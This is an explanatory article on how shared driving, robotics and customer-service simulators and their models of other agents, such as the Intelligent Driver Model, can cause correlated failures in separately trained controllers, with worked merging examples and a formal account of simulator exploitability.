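# Shared simulators and common models of other agents as a source of correlated failure

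## What are shared simulators and counterpart models, and what is the worry about them?

A controller is an automated system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a driving system, the software that runs a power inverter, or a software agent that answers customers' requests. Many developers train their controllers instead of writing every rule by hand. Much of the training and testing takes place in a simulator, a program that imitates the part of the world where the controller will work. The simulator needs to include other agents, such as drivers, machines or customers, and a counterpart model is its stand-in for one of them. When separate developers use the same simulator or counterpart model, a mistake in it can reach all of their products, and products from rival companies can then fail in the same situations.

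### A car that learns to merge

When a self-driving car joins a busy motorway from an on-ramp, its controller observes nearby traffic and chooses the car's next move many times a second. It does this with a policy, a learned rule that turns observations into actions. *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (2024) describes an experiment in which software projects the merging car onto the main road, as if it had already joined. The policy bases its actions on the projected car, the two vehicles ahead of it and the two behind. Its task is to keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, ride smoothly, and avoid stopping or making the car behind brake sharply.

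The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. *Towards Robust On-Ramp Merging via Augmented Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the training loop. The simulator passes the state of the traffic to the policy, the policy returns an action, and the simulator computes the next state and sends back a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Many early attempts end in collisions. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* that safety violations are unavoidable while a policy explores, which is a strong reason to let it explore in a simulator rather than on a motorway.

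Testing faces a similar obstacle. Showing with statistical confidence that a driving system kills no more people than human drivers do would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on real roads, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). A simulator can easily repeat a rare hazard and run many copies in parallel, but every part of it only approximates the real thing. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) describes the common practice of training a policy in an approximate simulator and then deploying it in the hope that it carries over. Often it does not, and a policy can solve a task perfectly in simulation but never solve it in reality.

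An open-loop test plays back a recording of real driving and scores how closely the system's planned path matches what the human driver did, but the plan never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, the simulated world reacts to what the controller does, so hesitating early on the ramp changes which gap is left at the end. Merging needs closed-loop tests, but even their results can be wrong in either direction. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, which are simulated failures that would not occur in reality, from false confidence, where simulated conditions are easier than real ones and a real failure doesn't appear in the test. Shared false confidence is the dangerous case here, because each developer would see a clean test.

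### Three things developers can share

A driving simulator combines several parts that are worth distinguishing. The physics and sensor simulation determines how the car responds to throttle and steering and what its cameras and laser scanners return. The test scenarios set the road, the weather and the initial traffic. The counterpart model determines what the other drivers do next.

The public benchmark nuPlan keeps these parts in separate modules. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple geometric vehicle model that moves the tested car, 73 scenario types taken from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities, and an interchangeable agent model that drives everyone else. Other simulators leave parts out. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026)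 sorts them into three groups. Sensor-level tools such as CARLA render what a camera would record, state-level tools such as Waymax are fast enough for billions of training steps, and traffic-level tools such as SUMO suit studies of whole road networks.

Two developers can therefore use the same simulator and different counterpart models, or the reverse. The merging experiment from 2022 and *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) both use SUMO. In the 2019 paper, the cars on the main road follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the closing speed. In the 2022 experiment, they follow the Krauss model instead. nuPlan and *Waymax* (2023) are separate simulators, but both supply traffic that runs on IDM, an overlap that counting simulators would miss.

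The counterpart model deserves the closest attention of the three, partly because developers multiply it. Rahmani and colleagues note that a common method models one driver and copies that model across the surrounding vehicles, so a single wrong habit can turn up in every car on the simulated motorway. One known gap in IDM is that a car responds only to the vehicle ahead of it, as Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) observe in *nuPlan-R*. In the merging example, a real driver who spots a car on the ramp may slow down to let it in or speed up to shut it out, but the basic IDM formula produces neither response until the merging car is in the lane. Peng and colleagues also found IDM cars so uncooperative at junctions that encounters became unrealistic and unsafe, so the errors don't always favour the tested car.

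Errors in the other shared parts matter too. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) traced a wrong ranking of driving agents on the NAVSIM benchmark to a numerical fault in code used to score every entrant. The fault did not involve how other drivers behave, though the finding applies only to the configuration that the audit examined.

### Replayed traffic and reactive traffic

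The simplest counterpart is a recording, which nuPlan calls a non-reactive log-replay agent. Each recorded vehicle follows the path that the sensors logged, whatever the tested car does. If the tested car merges into a gap two seconds earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind drives into it. *NuPlan* (2021), the first paper on the benchmark, attributes the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to replayed vehicles running into the car under test.

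In nuPlan's version of reactive agents, each vehicle starts from its logged position and speed, then follows the centre line of its lane while IDM sets its acceleration, so it slows for a car that pulls in ahead. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that this cuts false collisions and lets scenarios run longer. They leave pedestrians and cyclists on replay because they judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model well. Waymax's IDM cars instead keep to the logged path and change only their speed. A newer option is to learn the other drivers' behaviour from data. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests against replayed cars, IDM cars and cars that run on SMART, a model trained on human driving, and Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones.

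The choice of counterpart model alone can change the result of an evaluation. *CaRL* (2025) reports scores for several planners across 1,118 nuPlan simulations, first against replayed traffic and then against IDM traffic. The size of the drop under IDM traffic varied. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, fell from 90 to 83 out of 100, while the paper's own planner fell only from 91.3 to 90.6. The human driver's recorded route fell from 93.5 to 80.3, presumably because a recording cannot adjust when surrounding vehicles behave differently than they did in the original drive. The scores do not show which kind of traffic is more realistic.

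### Blind spots, correlated failure and monoculture

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate a blind spot with a driving policy trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the policy keeps going with full confidence when it should pull over for an ambulance. They formally define a simulator state as a blind spot if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that the policy cannot distinguish from that state. Similarly, a merging policy that observes only positions and speeds cannot distinguish between two drivers at the same distance and speed when one is about to yield and the other is about to accelerate. More practice in the same simulator cannot help, because the simulator does not model the difference. For comparing developers, it is more useful to define a blind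 spot slightly more widely, as any set of real situations that a controller handles badly and that its training and tests did not reveal.

Failures are correlated when separate systems fail in the same situations more often than they would if they failed independently. In a simulator monoculture, most developers of one kind of system depend on the same simulator, scenarios or counterpart model. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pest can destroy a single-crop harvest, and it reached machine learning through work on hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each of them alone.

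Users of a shared simulator each train their own policies with it rather than adopting one algorithm. Their situation is closer to the one studied in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and Kumar, 2022), which tested whether systems that share components produce more uniform outcomes. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, while sharing pre-trained models had mixed effects that depended on how each developer adapted them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes how shared data can have this effect. If a rare group of people is missing from a common dataset, every model trained on it may reject the group's members, even though each model is accurate overall. The equivalent in traffic would be a common simulator that lacks a rare kind of driver.

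Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have overstated the problem of monoculture. They argue that a shared hiring algorithm does not shut more people out of work, because when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without work whichever algorithms firms use. This argument does not apply to driving, because the number of collisions is not fixed. Their argument that faults are easier to detect and remove when they come from a single algorithm may still apply.

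Systems can also fail together for reasons unrelated to simulators. One such reason, easily mistaken for a shared blind spot, is a common part in the deployed product. If two carmakers buy the same braking software, their cars will have the same bug, and comparing the parts lists would reveal why. A simulator isn't shipped with the car, so two cars can inherit the same error from one without sharing any code.

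The other possible cause is difficulty. A short ramp, low sun and a solid line of lorries would trouble any driver. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by the software researchers Knight and Leveson on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. A joint failure is therefore weak evidence about its cause. A better test is to compare how often systems with and without a common simulator fail together in equally difficult situations.

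### The worry as a chain of five links

The case against shared simulators depends on a sequence of five claims. Any of them could be false, and evidence for one does little to support the next, so each needs to be tested separately.

1. Developers share a model. Two companies train their merging policies against the same counterpart model, perhaps without knowing it. The link breaks if each company builds its own, or swaps out the public one, which tools such as Waymax allow.

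2. The model is wrong somewhere. This is true of nearly every model, so the real issue is whether the error falls where it affects safety. Evidence on that is thin. Of the 235 studies of driving simulation that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 measured the gap with reality in more than one way (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes), and even that breadth does not establish which discrepancies change a test's verdict.

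3. Each policy inherits the error. The 2019 merging experiment counted a merge as a success if the car got through without stopping or colliding, however hard the traffic behind had to brake. A policy could meet that standard by cutting in on simulated drivers who always brake in time. Safeguards may catch this. Li and colleagues put a filter between their policy and the car that blocks any action likely to end in a collision, though the filter has to predict what the surrounding cars will do, and that prediction is a counterpart model as well.

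4. The policies inherit it in the same places. Companies choose different sensors, rewards and training methods, and one policy may come to depend on a flaw that another never touches. The uneven losses in *CaRL* when the traffic model changed are a small sign that this link cannot be taken for granted.

5. The systems meet those places together, or meet each other there. Two cars with one blind spot, on different roads in different years, cause two separate accidents. A sudden change in how people drive could expose both in the same week, and joint failures of that kind can cost far more than the failure rate of either system suggests. The systems may also collide with each other: one company's car comes down the ramp, another company's car is already in the lane, and both learned to drive among simulated humans who give way.

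## How much do separate developers really share?

Published counts of the simulators developers use make driving research look fairly diverse, but they usually cover only the software. The traffic models and recordings inside the simulators overlap more than the different names suggest. Evidence about commercial products is much weaker, because few companies describe the simulators they rely on.

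### Simulators in driving research

The open-source simulator CARLA is the most common choice in the published counts. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 182 of the 235 studies they reviewed used a simulation platform, and 45 of those used CARLA. IPG CarMaker, a commercial vehicle simulator, and Unity, a general-purpose game engine, came next with 16 studies each, followed by MATLAB/Simulink with 13 and SUMO with 12. Another 11 studies used a custom or research simulator.

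*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) reviews research on corner cases, the rare situations that driving systems handle poorly, and reports a similar pattern. CARLA appeared in 21 studies, or 19%, the same share as in the other review's 235 studies. LGSVL appeared in 12, and SUMO and MATLAB/Simulink in five each.

Neither count puts any simulator near a majority, so this part of the literature is not a monoculture as far as software goes. If two of the 182 simulation studies were picked at random, the chance that both used CARLA would be about 6%, and the chance that they shared any of the five leading platforms would be at most about 8%.

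That conclusion may not extend to other kinds of driving research. Both reviews cover work on the reality gap or on rare hazards, where researchers may choose a simulator for its cameras or physics. Researchers who work only on planning could choose differently. The count also omits some users, because twelve papers in the corner-case review named no simulator, possibly because they used proprietary tools, according to the review.

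Concentration can also change unintentionally. LGSVL's developer discontinued the simulator in 2022, so teams that had built their tests on it must either keep running unsupported software or move to one of the remaining tools.

Even a simulator with a minority share can have many users. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) analysed around 100 peer-reviewed papers that train, test or validate reinforcement-learning policies in the CARLA simulator. The review covered only CARLA papers, so it doesn't show CARLA's share of the field, but it does indicate how many projects a single fault in CARLA could reach. The policies in those papers have different rewards and different inputs, such as camera images, laser scans, overhead maps or exact positions from the simulator. But they have the same environment, including a set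 of towns and traffic configurations that recur across the benchmarks.

### The traffic and recordings inside the simulators

Like nuPlan and Waymax, *MetaDrive* (2021), a simulator that can generate new road layouts, supplies IDM traffic. The SUMO documentation, however, lists the Krauss model as the default and IDM as an alternative. CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, which moves the background cars, uses its own rules.

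| Simulator | Source of the scenes | Traffic that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Recordings from four cities | Replay, or IDM cars that follow the centre of the lane |
| Waymax | Recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Replay, or IDM cars that keep to their recorded paths |
| MetaDrive | Generated maps, or maps from the Argoverse and Waymo datasets | IDM by default on generated maps; IDM or replay on imported ones |
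| SUMO | Road networks that the user supplies | Krauss model by default |
| CARLA | Artificial towns | Cars that plan a path, check it for hazards and use a feedback controller to reach a target speed |

IDM is the common model of other cars in simulators that start from recorded driving and on MetaDrive's generated roads. A flaw specific to IDM would therefore not affect a policy trained only among CARLA's built-in cars.

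Default settings matter because a team that studies cameras or route planning has little reason to replace the traffic that comes with the software. *Waymax* includes IDM cars so that people can start training without building a driver model. In SUMO, passenger cars have a default braking limit of 4.5 metres per second squared, which the Krauss model treats as a hard limit and IDM treats less strictly. Two teams that keep SUMO's defaults will train among drivers with the same braking limit.

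Two teams may both use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for simulated traffic but choose different gaps and braking rates, so that one trains among patient drivers and the other among pushy ones. Counting the papers that mention IDM would miss this difference. Measuring the overlap would require knowing which teams kept the simulator's built-in traffic, and which parameter values they used as well as which model.

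Several simulators also share recorded traffic data. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 100,000 nine-second clips of real traffic. Waymax loads these clips by default, MetaDrive can import maps from Waymo's data, and GPUDrive contains 160,147 scenarios from the same dataset. A researcher who checks a Waymax result in GPUDrive changes the software, but the car may still start from the same moments on the same streets.

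Teams that rely on the same recordings also lack data on the same driving conditions. Karnchanachari and colleagues left heavy rain and night driving out of nuPlan because those conditions would have reduced the quality of their automatic labels. As a result, the recordings don't show how people drive differently at night and in heavy rain. Darkness itself would not confuse a planner tested on nuPlan, because the planner usually receives the positions of other vehicles directly. Karnchanachari and colleagues state the exclusion openly, so a careful developer can test those conditions elsewhere, but developers get no such warning about a mistake in the driver model that nobody has noticed.

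### Companies that buy simulation and companies that build it

Commercial developers can choose between building a digital twin, which is a software replica of a specific real vehicle, and using a general-purpose simulator such as Siemens PreScan or ESI Pro-SiVIC. Most academic groups lack that choice. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), who draw this distinction in *Two is Better Than One*, describe digital twins as limited to big companies because they are expensive and can take up to five years to develop. Their examples include Waymo's Simulation City and Wayve's Infinity Simulator.

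A private digital twin reduces sharing but may not remove it. According to Biagiola and colleagues, manufacturers outsource most of their testing to small and medium-sized companies, which have no access to the twins and use general-purpose simulators as a cheaper alternative. Two carmakers with separate in-house simulators could still have their systems tested in the same commercial simulator, perhaps by the same contractor. It is hard to establish how often this happens, partly because owners of digital twins regard them as a competitive advantage and are reluctant to disclose them.

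Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, built its own simulator, Waabi World, and has published more about its quality than most developers have. In *Simulator realism* (2025), Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, reports a realism score of 99.7%. Waabi recreates a real driving scene in the simulator, runs the same version of its driving software in both, and measures how far apart the two paths are. The score is one minus the average relative distance, expressed as a percentage. This is a better check than comparing how realistic the images look, because errors in the simulated sensors, vehicle physics and reactions of other drivers can all affect the result.

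The score is still the company's own measure, and an average can hide the cases that matter most. An average relative distance of 0.3% would result if 997 of 1,000 scenes matched perfectly and the other three were off by 100%. Urtasun calls the paired tests extensive but doesn't give their number, and her five example scenes are mostly lane changes and merges, with scores between 99.0% and 99.8%. Her figures support the claim that Waabi World reproduces ordinary motorway driving well, but they provide much less evidence about how its simulated drivers behave in the few seconds before a crash.

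Applied Intuition, which sells software to companies that build vehicles and autonomous machines, has the most striking customer figure of any supplier. It stated in a May 2026 press release that 18 of the top 20 global automakers trust its "solutions" (Applied Intuition, 2026). The company sells development tools, operating systems and driving software, and a carmaker that bought only one of these would count. The figure therefore doesn't show that 18 automakers test their cars in one simulator, which would be strong evidence of monoculture.

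The company's customer page, *18 of the top 20 automakers trust our solutions*, presents Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, as users of its simulation. Although this is marketing material, it is reasonable evidence that separate developers buy simulation tools from the same supplier. It does not show that they use the same simulated traffic, because a customer can load its own scenarios into the simulator and may be able to replace the driver model too.

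Applied Intuition also offers carmakers complete driver-assistance software for motorway driving, as described in *Advancing Autonomy* (2026). If two brands bought it, their cars would share that software, so a joint failure would not by itself point to the simulator.

Simulation suppliers may themselves rely on a common source. According to the same announcement, Applied Intuition's development and validation tools will incorporate Cosmos, a family of generative models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, to add variety in weather, lighting and behaviour to sensor data. If competing suppliers also adopted Cosmos, a carmaker could switch supplier and still receive synthetic scenes from the same models. Whether an error in Cosmos would then spread depends on how much of the training and testing uses those scenes.

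Deliberate sharing is easiest to see in the American military. According to the press release that contains the 18-of-20 claim, the US Department of War has chosen Applied Intuition to build a platform for its Autonomy Factory programme. The platform is meant to give program offices, developers and operators a shared environment for developing, validating and certifying autonomous systems. The stated reason is that the military services have each built their own digital test environments from scratch, leaving them with disconnected tools and months of manual scenario writing.

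That is a real cost, and a common platform could reduce it. But the plan also puts development and certification in one environment, so a contractor's system might be evaluated for approval against the same simulated adversaries it trained against. The announcement doesn't specify whether each program must use the same counterpart models or can bring its own. It is a vendor's description of a new project, so it is evidence of an intention to share, not of how much the services share today.

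### Robots share physics more often than drivers

Robot arms and walking robots often have to deal with objects or floors rather than other agents, so the relevant shared component is the physics engine, which computes how bodies move, collide and slide. An error in how a simulated cup slips between two fingers could cause correlated failures, just as an error in how a simulated driver yields could.

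*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes physics engines from the simulation platforms that surround them with scenes, sensors and robot models. MuJoCo, Bullet and NVIDIA's PhysX are engines, while Gazebo, Habitat and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim are platforms. Developers who use different platforms can still share an engine. CARLA uses PhysX for its vehicle dynamics, and Isaac Sim also uses PhysX, so a car developer working in CARLA and a robot developer working in Isaac Sim may depend on the same collision code.

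One platform can also offer several engines. Wong and colleagues cite a comparison of manipulation tasks in the simulator V-REP, where the error in the simulated position was 133.61 with the Bullet engine and 45.46 with the Newton engine. Switching from Bullet to Newton therefore cut the error by about two-thirds. Two laboratories that both report using V-REP could have quite different simulation errors.

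MuJoCo and NVIDIA's tools are well known, but it is much less clear how many robot developers depend on them. Different tasks lead developers to use different simulators to some extent. A wheeled robot indoors may need only simple collisions and camera images, whereas an underwater vehicle needs a simulator that models buoyancy, drag and currents. Within one type of task, though, fewer engines are suitable, and a common error would matter most there because the robots would be doing the same job.

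### Learned drivers that anyone can download

Better models of other road users could make driving developers more alike, because a team that publishes a realistic simulated driver gives other teams a reason to abandon their own weaker versions. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained such drivers on 10,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and released them for use in GPUDrive.

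The agents learned by self-play, with one policy controlling every vehicle in a scene and improving by driving among copies of itself. Each agent received a reward for reaching the recorded human's final position and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. Training took 24 hours on a single graphics processor. In 10,000 unseen scenarios, the agents reached their goals 99.8% of the time. On average, 0.44% of the vehicles in a scene collided and 0.31% went off the road.

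Those results compare well with the main alternative, training a model to imitate recorded drivers. Waymo runs a public competition for realistic simulated road users, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Cornelisse and colleagues report that vehicles from the leading 2024 entries collided with others in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%, though the recorded humans almost never did either. A developer who tests a car among such agents has to work out whether each simulated crash was the car's fault.

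A low crash rate doesn't show that the agents drive like people, however, and the reward in this experiment didn't measure that. The agents also have no memory and see only what is within 50 metres at the current moment, so they cannot notice that a car beside them has been drifting towards the lane marking for several seconds. Because they learned among copies of themselves, they may also have picked up habits that work well with each other but that human drivers don't follow. If many companies tested against the published agents, they would all be using unusually competent drivers with the same habits.

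The published agents make a common learned counterpart available, but it is uncertain whether developers will adopt it. Training takes little compute, which makes the published agents easy to use but also lets a laboratory with one graphics processor train its own in a day. Cornelisse and colleagues also report that a user can adjust the agents to unfamiliar scenes within minutes. Even teams that train their own agents may start from the Waymo recordings, in which case they would share the streets and starting positions but not the agents.

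### Simulated customers and training environments for sale

In tau-bench, a benchmark for software agents that handle customers' requests, a language model plays the customer. The agent has to find out what the customer wants through conversation and then carry out the request. The test is closed-loop because the simulated customer's next message depends on what the agent has just written.

Two developers who use the same benchmark, with the same language model playing the customer, test against a common counterpart, much like two driving teams that both use IDM. Companies that write their own customer scripts could also have this overlap if they use the same language model to act them out. Every simulated customer may then have that model's habits, such as explaining a problem clearly or staying polite when the agent makes a mistake. Those habits are harmless only if real customers have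 them too. Developers can check by giving people and simulated customers the same tasks and comparing how the same agents perform with each.

AI laboratories can buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces or websites with tasks and automatic scoring, instead of building them. How much the laboratories share then depends on whether the vendor may sell the same environment to more than one of them. A non-exclusive sale exposes several laboratories to the same errors, while an exclusive contract keeps errors in the environment with one buyer, although the vendor could still pass them on by reusing its scoring code or simulated users in another project. The number of vendors or the amount laboratories spend is not enough to determine the extent of sharing without the contract terms.

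### From research papers to products

The research figures are not a reliable estimate for industry, because researchers and companies choose simulators for different reasons. An academic group needs other people to be able to reproduce its results, so it has a strong incentive to use the same public benchmark and built-in traffic as everyone else. A company that operates in a few cities cares more about whether the simulator matches those cities. It may have its own recordings for that purpose, and may use a shared benchmark only as a convenient first test.

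A company's public tools are not a reliable guide to its private ones either. Researchers at Waymo and Google DeepMind created Waymax, which includes cars controlled by IDM, but that does not imply that Waymo uses IDM to test its vehicles. The published literature is also biased. Karnchanachari and colleagues note that many published planning methods used proprietary simulators and did not provide enough information for others to reproduce the results. Literature reviews can describe such simulators only as far as their owners allow.

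Simulators that are kept secret may still be similar, though. IDM is a published formula that any engineer can add to a private simulator in an afternoon, and public recordings are just as easy to download. Companies may also buy from the same suppliers or use the same testing contractors. Two firms could truthfully say they built their simulators in-house and still use the same model of motorway drivers.

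Urtasun argues that every developer of self-driving vehicles should have to publish a measure of its simulator's realism. Such scores would help buyers and regulators judge quality but not overlap, because two simulators could score equally well whether their driver models were identical or completely different. To measure overlap between actual products, an outsider would need to know which driver model each company uses, with what parameter values, which recordings it starts from, and who supplied them. A regulator could collect those details confidentially and publish only how many companies gave the same answers.

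## How does an error in a simulator end up in a trained controller?

A mistake in a simulated driver hurts nobody while it stays inside the computer. It reaches the road only if it changes what the trained policy does, or hides something that the policy does badly. For a single developer, this can happen in three ways:

1. Training rewards behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.
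2. The simulator never produces some situation, so the policy never learns to handle it.
3. The tests contain the same error as the training, so a policy that would fail on the road passes.

The merging car can suffer from all three, and one omission in the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is enough to show how.

### A simulated driver with no reaction time

The IDM formula uses a car's speed $v$, its gap $s$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, write it in two parts:

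$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

- $a$ is the driver's maximum acceleration, which a car starting from rest on an empty road would use.
- $(v/v_0)^4$ reduces the acceleration as the car approaches the driver's desired speed $v_0$, and cancels it completely at that speed.
- $(s^*/s)^2$ is the braking term. It compares the gap the driver wants, $s^*$, with the actual gap. If the actual gap is half the desired one, the term equals 4, and a car with $a$ = 1 m/s² brakes at between 3 and 4 m/s².
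- The desired gap $s^*$ adds up three distances. $s_0$ is the space left in standing traffic, and $vT$ is the distance the car covers during a chosen time headway $T$. The last distance is extra room for closing in on a slower car. It depends on a comfortable braking rate $b$ and disappears when both cars drive at the same speed.

Treiber and colleagues mostly use a desired speed of 128 km/h, a headway of 1.1 s, $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 1.5 m/s² and $s_0$ = 2 m. With those values, a car following another at a steady 25 m/s has a desired gap of 29.5 m. If the car ahead is 10 m/s slower, the desired gap grows to about 132 m.

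Every quantity in the formula refers to the present moment, so the simulated driver responds to a change the instant it happens. Treiber and colleagues list instantaneous reaction among the defining features of models of this type. They also warn against treating the headway $T$ as a reaction time, because $T$ describes how closely a driver likes to follow, not the driver's physiology. To add a delay, a programmer has to feed the formula the speeds and gap from, say, one second earlier. The simulator's time steps don't supply that delay, since results were essentially identical for any step shorter than 0.2 s.

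The formula also puts no limit on braking. For a car closing at 10 m/s on another car 12 m ahead, the values above produce a deceleration of about 119 m/s², or twelve times the acceleration of gravity. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), a study of what a remotely driven vehicle should do when its connection drops, used an adjusted version of IDM because the original can produce unlimited deceleration. Simulators usually cap braking, and the cap determines when a simulated driver can crash. According to *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), IDM cars avoid every collision as long as they stay within their physical braking limits.

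### A merge that is safe only in simulation

Suppose a car merges at 15 m/s and holds that speed. The car behind it in the lane is doing 25 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². The follower has to lose 10 m/s of closing speed before the gap runs out. If it brakes at once, it needs

10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 m.

A driver who takes one second to react closes another 10 m before braking, and so needs a gap of 16.25 m rather than 6.25 m. Any gap between those two distances is safe in the simulator but leads to a collision on the road.

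| Gap at the merge | Follower with no delay | Follower with a 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 0.75 m to spare | Hits at 10 m/s |
| 10 m | 3.75 m to spare | Hits at 10 m/s |
| 12 m | 5.75 m to spare | Hits at about 8.2 m/s |
| 14 m | 7.75 m to spare | Hits at 6 m/s |
| 16 m | 9.75 m to spare | Hits at 2 m/s |
| 17 m | 10.75 m to spare | 0.75 m to spare |

In the simulator, a merge with a 12 m gap doesn't look like a near miss. The real follower closes 10 m of that gap before braking, slows little over the last 2 m, and hits the merging car while travelling about 30 km/h faster than it.

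The width of the dangerous interval is the closing speed multiplied by the delay, here 10 m, so better brakes would shift the interval without narrowing it. If the follower can brake at only 6 m/s², the interval runs from 8.3 m to 18.3 m.

The numbers in the example are ordinary. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses a variant of IDM, adds reaction times by hand with a mean of 0.92 s and a standard deviation of 0.28 s, and caps braking at 6 m/s². A follower that brakes at 8 m/s² has to react within 0.575 s to avoid a car that merges 12 m ahead. With the paper's reaction times, more than nine in ten drivers would be too slow.

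If anything, 8 m/s² is too high for a human driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes the "careful and competent" human driver defined in UN Regulation 157, a rule for automated vehicles. That driver brakes at up to 7.59 m/s² and takes about 0.6 s to reach that rate, and this delay alone adds nearly 3 m to the distance needed. Another reference driver based on the same regulation reacts in 0.35 s and brakes at 6 m/s². It would need 11.8 m, so it would just avoid the car that merges at 12 m. The same manoeuvre could therefore cause a crash in front of a human driver but not in front of an automated car.

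Treiber and colleagues argue that IDM can omit the delay because human drivers compensate for slow reactions by looking several cars ahead and extrapolating from what they see. When the researchers added both the delays and this anticipation to IDM, long lines of simulated cars stayed stable with reaction times of up to 1.5 s, and the broad patterns of congestion were the same as in the simple model. Leaving out both is a reasonable shortcut for a study of traffic jams.

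A merge is different because the gap ahead of the follower shrinks abruptly when the new car enters the lane, so the driver can't extrapolate the new gap from the old one. The one-second figure fits a driver who is taken by surprise. A driver who has noticed the car on the ramp might already be easing off, which would shorten the effective delay and narrow the dangerous interval.

The interval comes from the difference between the simulated follower and the real one, not from the merging car's policy, so changing the policy's sensors or neural network would not shift it. Whether the car ever merges into a gap in that interval depends largely on the reward.

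### When the reward favours the error

Suppose the reward gives 1 point for a successful merge and deducts 0.05 for each second of waiting and 10 for a collision. These values are made up but plausible. The car can merge into a 12 m gap now or wait four seconds for a 40 m gap. In the simulator, the tight merge scores 1 and waiting scores 0.8, so training will favour the tight merge after trial and error has found it just a few times.

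If a fraction $p$ of followers on the road fail to stop in time, the tight merge scores 1 − 11$p$ on average. Once $p$ exceeds 1.8%, that is worse than waiting. With the reaction times above, the merge would score about −9.

A different reward can avoid this problem without correcting the simulator. If the reward drops by 0.5 when the policy forces the car behind to brake harder than 4 m/s², the tight merge scores only 0.5 and the policy learns to wait. It then avoids the situations where the simulated driver's error matters. But such penalties only work for errors that somebody anticipated, and they rely on the simulated follower's braking being roughly right.

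Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University define the problem formally in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Let $J_{sim}$ and $J_{real}$ be the average total reward that a policy earns in the simulator and in reality. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{sim}(\pi) > J_{sim}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{real}(\pi') > J_{real}(\pi).$$

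In the merging example, $\pi$ takes the tight gap and $\pi'$ waits. The simulator's ranking of policies is what matters, and it can be wrong even when the simulator predicts most things accurately.

If the set of policies is rich enough to allow small adjustments in every direction, a simulator provably cannot be merely coarse, scoring some different policies as equal but never reversing a ranking. At any given policy, some direction of adjustment raises the simulated score fastest, and some direction raises the real score fastest. If the two directions differ, there is a small step that raises one score and lowers the other, so the simulator and reality rank the policies before and after the step in opposite orders. The simulator avoids such reversals only if the two directions agree at every policy, in which case it ranks all policies exactly as reality does. The result also holds among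 policies that are close to optimal.

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper also gives an upper limit on their size. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next, and let $H$ be roughly the number of steps over which the policy plans. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no reversal can be larger than about $\delta H^2$. With $\delta$ = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 out of a possible 10 points (1%) for a plan of 10 steps, and 10 out of a possible 100 (10%) for a plan of 100 steps. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 100 steps is ten seconds, about the length of a merge.

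That limit can be weak when a simulator leaves out reaction time. Because $\delta$ is the largest difference anywhere, a simulator that is almost perfect on the open motorway can still have a $\delta$ close to 1 if real and simulated followers behave entirely differently in the second after a merge. The guarantee then covers little more than a single step.

The proofs apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, and driving on a real motorway isn't one of them. They also show only that a reversed pair exists, not whether training will find it or how bad it will be.

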